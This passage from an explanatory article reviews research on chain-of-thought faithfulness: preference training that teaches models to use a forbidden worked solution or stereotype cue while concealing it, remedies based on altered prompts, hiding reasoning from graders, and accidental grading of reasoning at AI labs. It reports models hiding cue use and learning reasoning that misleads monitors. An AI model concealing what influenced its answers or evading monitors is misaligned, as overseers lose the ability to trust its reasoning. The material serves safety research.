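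The smaller writer is a clearer case of hiding, because it learned to use the solution far more but almost never acknowledged it. With the larger judge, its greedy accuracy gap on mathematics rose from 7.9 to 26.2 points, while its acknowledgement gap fell from 2.8 to 0.5.

### Evidence from an altered prompt

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model some evidence about what influenced the answer:

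1. The model responds to the original prompt.
2. It also responds to the altered prompt, which lacks the cue.
3. A program compares the two final answers.
4. If the comparison suggests that the cue mattered, the program adds a disclaimer to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
5. The reward model scores the response with the disclaimer attached.

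They tried two rules for step 4. Variant D adds the disclaimer whenever the two answers differ. Variant C adds it only if the original answer is the cued one and the other isn't. If the model answers 75 minutes when given the solution to the tablet problem and 60 without it, D wrongly marks the answer as copied, while C doesn't. But C requires the developer to know the correct or stereotyped answer, whereas D needs no labels.

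With the best of 16 responses and the larger reward model, the rates of cued answers were:

| Task | Ordinary judge | Variant D | Variant C | Cue removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 92.3% | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| Pronouns | 72.4% | 65.7% | 57.5% | 51.5% |

If the remedy worked perfectly, the rates would match those in the last column. C closed 41% of the gap for mathematics and 71% for pronouns, while D closed 9% and 32%. Neither made the chosen explanations much more likely to admit using the cue. With C, the acknowledgement rate was 1.8% for mathematics and 29.0% for pronouns, almost the same as with the ordinary judge. This is as expected, because the program adds the disclaimer whether or not the response admits using the cue, so the remedy discourages using the cue but doesn't reward admitting it.

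Chance also triggers some of the disclaimers. Suppose a model ignores the solution and solves a problem 60% of the time. Each correct response has a 40% chance of being paired with a wrong response to the altered prompt, in which case C would add a false disclaimer. This penalises correct answers to hard problems, which lowers accuracy even if the model never copied anything. Some of the 41% may therefore not be a reduction in copying. Sampling several responses to each altered prompt would reduce these errors but take more compute.

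For DPO, the table shows the percentage of responses that Ferreira and colleagues counted as unfaithful, with the larger judge ranking the training pairs:

| Task and decoding | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | DPO with D | DPO with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, greedy | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Mathematics, majority | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Pronouns, greedy | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
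| Pronouns, majority | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

Across both judges, the remedy gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons. The exceptions were D's two mathematics results in this table.

The improvement on pronouns is smaller than it looks from these figures. Averaged over both judges and decoding methods, D narrowed the gap in stereotyped answers by 7.8 points. More than half of that narrowing came from the altered prompts, where the models chose the pronoun matching the missing profession's stereotype more often. When the profession was present, every model trained with D or C still gave more stereotyped answers than the untrained model. Attempts to reduce stereotypes with DPO on pairs from an answer key had better results on gender questions.

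The extra computation is modest. The developer generates one more response for each candidate when selecting a response or building preference pairs, and doesn't have to retrain the reward model. Altering the prompt is harder, because someone has to know which cue to remove and remove it without changing anything else. A worked solution is easy to delete, but an article's political slant runs through the whole text. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having one language model look for listed attributes in a prompt and another rewrite the prompt without them, but they did not test this.

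### How far the results extend

Both tasks combine a useful cue, a rule against using it and a judge that favours the answers the cue leads to. Without the rule, the reward model had no basis for penalising a response that acknowledged the cue. The experiments therefore show that CoT hacking can happen but provide little evidence of how common it is in ordinary requests.

The same conflict could arise for a summariser if a developer told it to ignore the newspaper's name and explain how it chose its points. A judge might then favour explanations stating that the name was ignored, whether or not that was true. In Ri and colleagues' experiment on political perspectives, the judge scored summaries without explanations, so this problem didn't arise.

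The models that wrote the answers were also small, and Ferreira and colleagues ran only one test on a new task, a preliminary one in which they gave the models trained on mathematics 300 questions about software principles. The gap was narrower than with ordinary DPO in two of four comparisons for D and three of four for C, mostly by amounts similar to the variation between training runs. Developers also can't assume that results for one cue apply to others. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where and how a cue is delivered.

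The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar result from reinforcement learning. Training on outcomes made a model exploit a misleading signal more often, but did not make it more likely to mention the signal in its reasoning. Both the training method and the models differ, so this is not a replication, but it suggests that the problem isn't specific to DPO.

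Another remedy is to add a stage of fine-tuning before preference training that encourages a model to acknowledge the cues it uses. Ferreira and colleagues describe this approach, from Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), but warn that preference training could undo its effect if the judge still penalises acknowledgements. The two approaches might therefore work better together.

### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

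Many current models write their reasoning separately from the final answer, so a developer can let the judge see only the answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. This is meant to keep the model from learning to evade monitoring of its thoughts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

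A monitor can still read the reasoning, provided its verdicts don't affect the reward. The advantage, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that ungraded reasoning may contain information that training penalises in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Grading the reasoning could remove that information without changing the behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025 in which models trained with a monitor of their reasoning learned to write reasoning that misled it.

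To compare this approach with the altered prompt, suppose a grader gives 3 points for a correct answer and takes away 2 if the text admits to using a forbidden solution:

| Response | Grader reads everything | Grader reads only the answer | Grader reads everything, plus accurate disclaimers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies and admits it | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Copies and conceals it | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Solves the problem itself | 3 | 3 | 3 |
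| Tries and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes the reward for concealment, but copying still scores as well as solving the problem. With accurate disclaimers, copying scores worse than solving the problem but still better than failing to solve it. For the mathematics task, the simplest fix would be to remove the worked solution from the training prompts. OpenAI also recommends in its guidelines reviewing training data and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment.

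The same survey reports that models trained only on outcomes acknowledge cues more often than models whose reward model also evaluates the reasoning. Withholding the reasoning from the reward model therefore seems better than grading it. However, the experiment with the misleading signal suggests that withholding it doesn't make a model disclose everything that influences its answer.

It also doesn't protect an explanation that forms part of the answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the reward model scored the explanation and answer as one text, and DPO trained the model on both. A developer could hide the explanation when ranking responses, but nothing would then check the quality of an explanation written for users.

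Training on answers can also affect the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this spillover. It probably happens because the same network writes both texts, so making a topic rarer in answers can make it rarer in the reasoning. The review adds that a model trained on earlier models' outputs may inherit their habits of leaving things out, even if no grader ever sees the new model's reasoning.

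The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, although monitorability fell on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than explanation faithfulness, because reasoning can reveal that a model is cheating without mentioning everything that influenced the answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

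### Accidental grading

A policy of withholding the reasoning from graders works only if developers follow it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken theirs by mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning in training for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

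OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis and thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models.

The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In Redwood Research's hypothetical case, the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those attempts, or 15 in every million overall, and the grader lowers the score only then. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same, because nothing else in its reasoning would change. The reviewer thought it unlikely,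 at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such statements. But training runs are now so large that even this fraction could amount to more training than most experiments on the subject have used.
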